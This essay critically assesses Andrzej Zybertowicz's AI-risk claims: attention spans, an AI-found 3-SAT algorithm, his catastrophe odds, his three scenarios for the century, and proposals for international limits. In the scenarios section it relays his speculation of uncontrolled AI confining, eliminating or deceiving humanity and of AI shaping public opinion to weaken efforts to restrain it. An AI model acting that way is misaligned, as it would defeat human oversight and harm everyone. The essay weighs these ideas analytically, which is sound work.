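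But the study does little to support his blaming digital technology. A decline that began around 1975 started long before the web and the smartphone, and the study's published scores end with papers from 2010. Park and colleagues concluded only that the trend "may reflect a fundamental shift in the nature of science and technology".

### The goldfish

The account of the lecture also states that people can concentrate for an average of eight seconds, one second less than a goldfish. The sentence is not in quotation marks and does not mention Zybertowicz, so the reporter may have added it. The comparison became famous through a 2015 Microsoft Canada report for advertisers, which took it from the website Statistic Brain. In 2017, the BBC journalist Simon Maybin contacted the organizations that the website listed as its sources, and they could find no research behind the figures.

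Better studies give a more mixed picture. Denise Andrzejewski and colleagues (2024) combined results from more than 20,000 people who had taken the same concentration test between 1990 and 2021. Adults became moderately better at it over that period, while children worked faster but made more mistakes. The psychologist Gloria Mark found that office workers stayed on one screen for about two and a half minutes in 2004, but for about 47 seconds in more recent studies. People still seem able to concentrate when a test requires it, but do so less when using their own devices. These findings fit his point about platforms competing for attention better than the goldfish comparison does.

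### A discovery by an AI

When asked about a Nobel Prize for AI, Zybertowicz said that no AI model had yet made a scientific discovery by itself, but that a prize would become necessary if a model came to know layers of reality that the human mind cannot reach. His claim about discoveries was defensible in March 2025. AI had already contributed to important discoveries, but people had generally designed the search and decided what counted as success.

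It is no longer true. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that one of the company's internal Claude models found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026), reports that OpenAI's AI refuted it the same month with a machine-checked proof. Zybertowicz's condition for the prize is a different matter, because researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Fortnow, so the result is within the reach of human minds.

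The discovery also complicates his view that the digital revolution is degrading science, because the same technology that can flood journals with mediocre papers can solve problems that had stumped experts for decades.

### One chance in a thousand

Zybertowicz said in the interview that, by his own estimate, humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through this phase without a catastrophe. He said that he develops the diagnosis in *Cyber kontra real* and *AI Eksploracja*, but he did not explain how he arrived at the number, when the phase ends or what counts as a catastrophe.

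The portal's introduction gives a clue to the last of these. It compares developing AI to crossing a minefield and puts the chance of getting across without losing a leg at 1 in 1,000. People usually survive losing a leg, so he may have meant any very serious disaster rather than extinction. That would make the number less extreme than Yampolskiy's 99%, which is for an existential catastrophe. It would also fit Zybertowicz's view in the 2024 talk that a moderate disaster might bring people to their senses. On that reading, he thinks some disaster is nearly certain and hopes it will be survivable.

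The minefield also shows how such a number could be justified. If crossing it took ten steps, each with an even chance of setting off a mine, the chance of getting across unhurt would be one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. To reach a similar figure for AI, Zybertowicz would have to name about ten separate dangers and show that each was as likely as not to end in catastrophe, even after people had dealt with the earlier ones. He does nothing like this in the interview. He says the risk of losing control grows exponentially once AI exceeds human mental abilities, but a probability can't keep growing exponentially, because it can't go above 100%.

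The estimate is also hard to reconcile with his proposed remedy, because even if regulation made a safe passage ten times more likely, the chance of catastrophe would still be 99%. He may have meant the chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing, in which case regulation could make a much bigger difference, but he does not say so.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Zybertowicz's remedy was an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. When the interviewer asked whether global regulation of AI was possible, he said that it depended on political will and cited Demis Hassabis, who had called for such a body. In the lecture, as Wójcik-Brzezińska quotes him, he said more urgently that there was no time left for debates.

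The portal inserted a note in his answer saying that Hassabis is not a Nobel laureate and that Zybertowicz might have meant a metaphor or another award. The note is wrong, because Hassabis had won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry five months earlier for using AI to predict protein structures. The printed answer does not mention the prize, so the editors seem to have removed his correct statement and added a mistaken correction.

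Zybertowicz cited Hassabis as an authority, although according to Michalewski, Zybertowicz had said a year earlier that the engineers at Hassabis's laboratory were playing with matches in a powder magazine. The two views are compatible. A warning from the head of a leading laboratory carries extra weight because strict regulation could cost his company money, although large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

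The proposal improves on the Great Slowdown, which had no authority to run it. But he did not say whether the agency could stop a company from training a model or only inspect it. He also did not say what would happen if a country refused to cooperate, as North Korea did when it expelled the atomic agency's inspectors in 2002, four years before it tested a nuclear weapon.

AI would also be harder to inspect in one respect Zybertowicz had stressed. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium because they are scarce and difficult to produce, but anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model can make more. An agency would probably have to monitor the advanced chips and large data centres that developers need to train the most powerful models. It could do little about the phones and social networks that took up so much of his lecture.

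## Three scenarios and the AI race (from spring 2025 to 2026)

The lecture and interview in Skierniewice are Zybertowicz's last known spoken appearances on AI. Searches found no interview, podcast or talk from April 2025 on, but they did not cover every large Polish broadcaster and podcast, so he may well have given some. In March 2026, the newest item on Dziennik.pl's page about him was the video interview from September 2024. The evidence for his later views comes from his essay on the 21st century for *Teologia Polityczna* and two columns in the weekly *Sieci*.

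The undated essay probably came out in the last weeks of 2025 or the first days of 2026. It appeared in the 500th issue of the journal's online weekly, and Teologia Polityczna's *Urodziny „Teologii Politycznej Co Tydzień”* describes a debate on 12 January at which the editors celebrated the weekly's tenth birthday and its 500 issues. The year was almost certainly 2026, because the essay treats the first quarter of the century as over and one panellist at the debate spoke of "Trump's America", which would have been premature eight days before the January 2025 inauguration.

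### Three futures

Zybertowicz starts from the damage he thinks digital tools have already done. People expected them to improve communication, speed up science and reduce inequality, and he says they did exactly the opposite. He calls the digital revolution the first great upheaval in history to actively make it harder for people to recognize what it is. The printing press casts doubt on that claim, since it spread witch-hunting manuals as well as science, and few people in its first century could have said where it was leading. He also says that institutions can no longer diagnose civilization's problems but that a few individuals still can. This makes his claim hard to test, because he can treat anyone who disagrees as another victim of the damage.

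He then sketches three ways the century could go, each in stages up to 2100. The least likely, at about 3%, is a painful path to human well-being. People increasingly see Big Tech's power, the rivalry between the United States and China, and techno-enthusiasm as leading humanity nowhere. Antitrust cases break the companies' monopoly, and brain implants promoted by billionaires cause health scandals. States that have fought "wars of algorithms" sign agreements, such as a United Nations treaty in 2035. Even then, the two decades after 2040 are hard. New rules cut the companies' profits and cause a recession, while automation puts so many people out of work that governments have to pay everyone a basic income. Technology settles into supporting human life only after 2060.

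Zybertowicz considers authoritarian rule with the help of AI the most likely scenario, at around 60%. In it, Big Tech blocks regulation through lobbying and ever more absorbing content. China exports a model he calls "digital Leninism", and the United States and other countries adopt it in the name of security. Technology booms in some regions while other regions collapse. In his examples, Asia surges ahead, Africa goes without life-saving technology, and cyberwars later black out parts of Europe. Civilization survives, but eventually nobody knows whether power lies with oligarchs or with AI models fighting each other behind the scenes.

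In the remaining scenario, uncontrolled AI eliminates humanity or dehumanizes it. States race towards the "singularity", the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Brain implants wear away people's identities, and simulations replace family relationships. Once AI develops by itself, it confines people to "mental reserves" to keep them out of its way. It finally wipes them out, perhaps through processes that use up the resources they need, or absorbs the survivors into an illusion of well-being. Zybertowicz says the thought that the human world will end troubles him less than the thought that it will lose its "human taste".

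The authoritarian scenario is the best supported of the three because it doesn't require AI to be smarter than people. Governments already use AI for surveillance, and companies already use it to decide what billions of people see. This scenario also includes the essay's most interesting idea, which is that if AI shapes public opinion, it can weaken the criticism that would lead people to restrain it, so restraint becomes harder the longer they wait. The elimination scenario depends much more on details he doesn't argue for, such as AI erasing the memories of the most talented people so that they can't organize resistance.

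### Why he expects shocks to do what arguments can't

Zybertowicz had said in 2024 that only a catastrophe of the right size would make people take AI seriously. In the essay, he explains why he has so little faith in argument. Supporters of decisive regulation would have to overcome disinformation, lobbying, polarization and echo chambers. He says nobody can do this by reasoning, presumably because these obstacles stop people from listening to reasons.

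Instead, he imagines growing numbers of wars, epidemics (including epidemics of artificially produced mental illness), financial crashes and battles between AI models, with millions of victims. He calls this "the coming wave", after a book by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, although Suleyman's wave is the new technologies themselves. The disasters discredit techno-enthusiasm and make people willing to listen to the school of thought that replaces it, which Zybertowicz calls "objective diagnosis". Its arguments then persuade those in power to regulate.

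The claim is too strong. In 1987 governments agreed to phase down the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, largely because scientists had warned them, and long before millions of people had died. Zybertowicz could answer that this was before social media and that only a few companies made the chemicals. But the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, after two decades of social media and without an AI disaster forcing it to. The act bans some of the practices he fears, including certain kinds of manipulation and "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated matters. He may not consider the act decisive enough, but it is evidence against the idea that argument achieves nothing.

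The essay makes clear that Zybertowicz is predicting a catastrophe that would serve as a warning, not wishing for one. Michalewski's paraphrase of the 2024 talk left this unclear. Zybertowicz describes the victims as part of what makes the path painful.

### What the percentages add up to

Zybertowicz says that nobody can rationally estimate the chance of the elimination scenario, because it depends on unpredictable factors such as the singularity. He says only that it seems much higher than the chance of the painful path, which he puts at 3%. He gives the remaining scenario 60%, so if the three scenarios cover every possible future, the chance of elimination is 37%. He does not give this number himself, but it fits his description, since it is about twelve times the chance of the painful path.

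The 3% and the 60% add up to 63%, so he could not defend them by saying that they apply only if AI stays under control and that he leaves open how likely that is. They would then have to add up to about 100%.

The 37% is better read as a ceiling, because Zybertowicz's three scenarios do not cover every possible future. For example, AI might bring large benefits and serious harms, governments might regulate it late and unevenly, and most people might go on living recognizable lives in countries no less free than today's. Any probability given to such a future has to be subtracted from the three scenarios. Michał Strachowski, a panellist at the weekly's birthday debate, expected something of this kind. According to Teologia Polityczna, he said the century would be neither radically different from the last one nor simply a continuation of it. He also pointed out that the threat of machine-made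 art is not new, since William Morris was already resisting it in the nineteenth century.

The 37% scenario includes futures in which people survive in a dehumanized form, so the figure is not a chance of extinction either. The broad question that Grace and colleagues put to AI researchers also covers more than extinction, and his ceiling is more than seven times the researchers' median answer of 5%. His answer to that question might be higher still, because his 60% scenario includes a world in which nobody knows whether AI models are in charge, which could also count as disempowerment.

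Zybertowicz openly says that his probabilities and dates are subjective, but that doesn't settle whether the percentages apply to the broad scenarios or to the detailed versions. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, because one more thing has to come true. Humanity is more likely to reach well-being eventually than to reach it through a treaty in 2035 and a recession after 2040. His percentages therefore make sense only for the broad scenarios, with the details as illustrations. His estimates would also be easier to judge if he had given some for events due within a year or two.

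### 3% and one in a thousand

In Skierniewice he had put humanity's chance of getting through this phase without a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. The 3% in the essay is the chance of reaching a good outcome after a catastrophe, since the painful path includes shocks with millions of victims. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that he had become more hopeful within a year.

The essay also supports the milder reading of "catastrophe" in the Skierniewice estimate, that it means a disaster humanity could survive. If Zybertowicz had meant extinction, his estimate would put its chance at 99.9%, but the essay leaves at most 37% for the scenario that includes extinction.

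If, as Zybertowicz estimates, a catastrophe is 99.9% likely and a good outcome only 3% likely, then only about 3% of futures with a catastrophe turn out well. In the authoritarian scenario, people live through cyberwars and blackouts and learn nothing. So in his view a shock is necessary for regulation but will almost certainly not be enough. This is much more pessimistic than expecting a disaster to bring people to their senses, and it weakens any case for waiting for one. Work that made a useful response more likely, such as drafting rules in advance, would be worth more.

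He sounds more hopeful in eglos.pl's coverage of Skierniewice, where AI can be "a tool of emancipation", provided people first regain power over the algorithms. Regaining that power would roughly mean taking the painful path.

### The columns of September 2026

Both *Sieci* columns are paywalled, with only their headlines and opening paragraphs public. In *Wszyscy głupi jesteśmy!* ("We Are All Stupid!"), published on 6 September, Zybertowicz (2026) says he means what the internet has done to people's understanding of the world and of themselves, and what AI is doing to it now, rather than the ancient kind of ignorance, in which people know only crumbs of a vast reality. He writes that the more chopped-up information people take in online, the less they understand, and he calls TikTok the master of chopping it up. He says social media do not deserve to be called social, because time online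 leaves people less time for each other, for nature and for their own minds.

The claim that "AI does not support mental work" appears in the headline, but the publicly available paragraphs are mostly about the internet and social media. Taken literally, the claim is false. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own fields. Those who could use ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work about 18% higher.

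A different claim, that AI can stop people from learning to do mental work themselves, has better support. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested it on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam where they couldn't use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. This supports Zybertowicz's worry about people handing over their thinking, but it also suggests that the harm depends a lot on how developers design the tool.

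According to another version of the headline, the digital revolution was meant to equalize opportunities but strengthens old divisions. Noy and Zhang found the reverse in their experiment, where ChatGPT helped weaker writers most and narrowed their gap with stronger ones. But they chose at random who got the tool. Outside the experiment, people with more money and education may get better tools and more practice, so AI could still widen old divisions.

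The column with Katarzyna Zybertowicz followed on 27 September. In it, she and Andrzej Zybertowicz recommend Tuchman's history of the fourteenth century as a study of how societies react to crises, and say they are intrigued by the analogy between the Black Death and a possible shock from poorly controlled AI. According to one headline, AI, unlike the plague, is a human product. People can therefore decide not to build it, but those who make money from it have a reason to continue.

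The Black Death is a discouraging example for anyone who hopes shocks will lead to sensible rules. In February 1349 the people of Strasbourg burned hundreds of their Jewish neighbours, whom many blamed for the disease. Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to isolate travellers from infected places only in 1377, almost thirty years after the plague arrived.

### Whether anyone can stop the race

The two authors call a technological race without sufficient safeguards the greatest threat. Zybertowicz explains in the essay that this worries him so much because nobody knows what AI may evolve into or how to stop the "digital arms race". A race is harder to end than an ideology, because even if every laboratory head gave up techno-enthusiasm tomorrow, each might carry on for fear that a less careful rival would get there first. Laboratories that all preferred a slower pace would still not slow down unless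 they could agree on a limit and check that the others were keeping to it.

In *AI zaczyna być zagrożeniem jak atom. Potrzebne są podobne ograniczenia* ("AI Is Becoming a Threat Like the Atom. Similar Restrictions Are Needed"), a column in *Rzeczpospolita* of 19 September, Chrabota (2026) recounts how President Donald Trump responded to a question about the growing number of warnings from the heads of technology companies. Trump answered that America was the leader and was ahead of China. Chrabota wants limits like those on nuclear technology, much as Zybertowicz had wanted an agency like the one for atomic energy.

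In September 2026, however, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump met Xi Jinping again in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. A channel for incidents could stop an accident from turning into a war, which matters to someone who expects AI to multiply other dangers. But the announcements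 don't oblige either country to train weaker models or delay training.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a brake. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival company, offered to cooperate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The proposal binds nobody, including OpenAI, until the laboratories agree on the limits, the measure and who does the checking.

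The proposal is still awkward for Zybertowicz, whose essay names Altman, in the scenario where Big Tech blocks regulation, as one of the billionaires pushing transhumanism on the elite. Well before the essay appeared, Altman had proposed limits on his own industry in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever. It called for an international authority, modelled on the atomic agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their use. Altman made both proposals without a disaster with millions of victims forcing him to. Zybertowicz could answer that no such authority exists more than three years later, and that a voluntary promise is a good way to delay a law. A fair test would be whether OpenAI holds back a model that exceeds an agreed limit while a competitor releases one.
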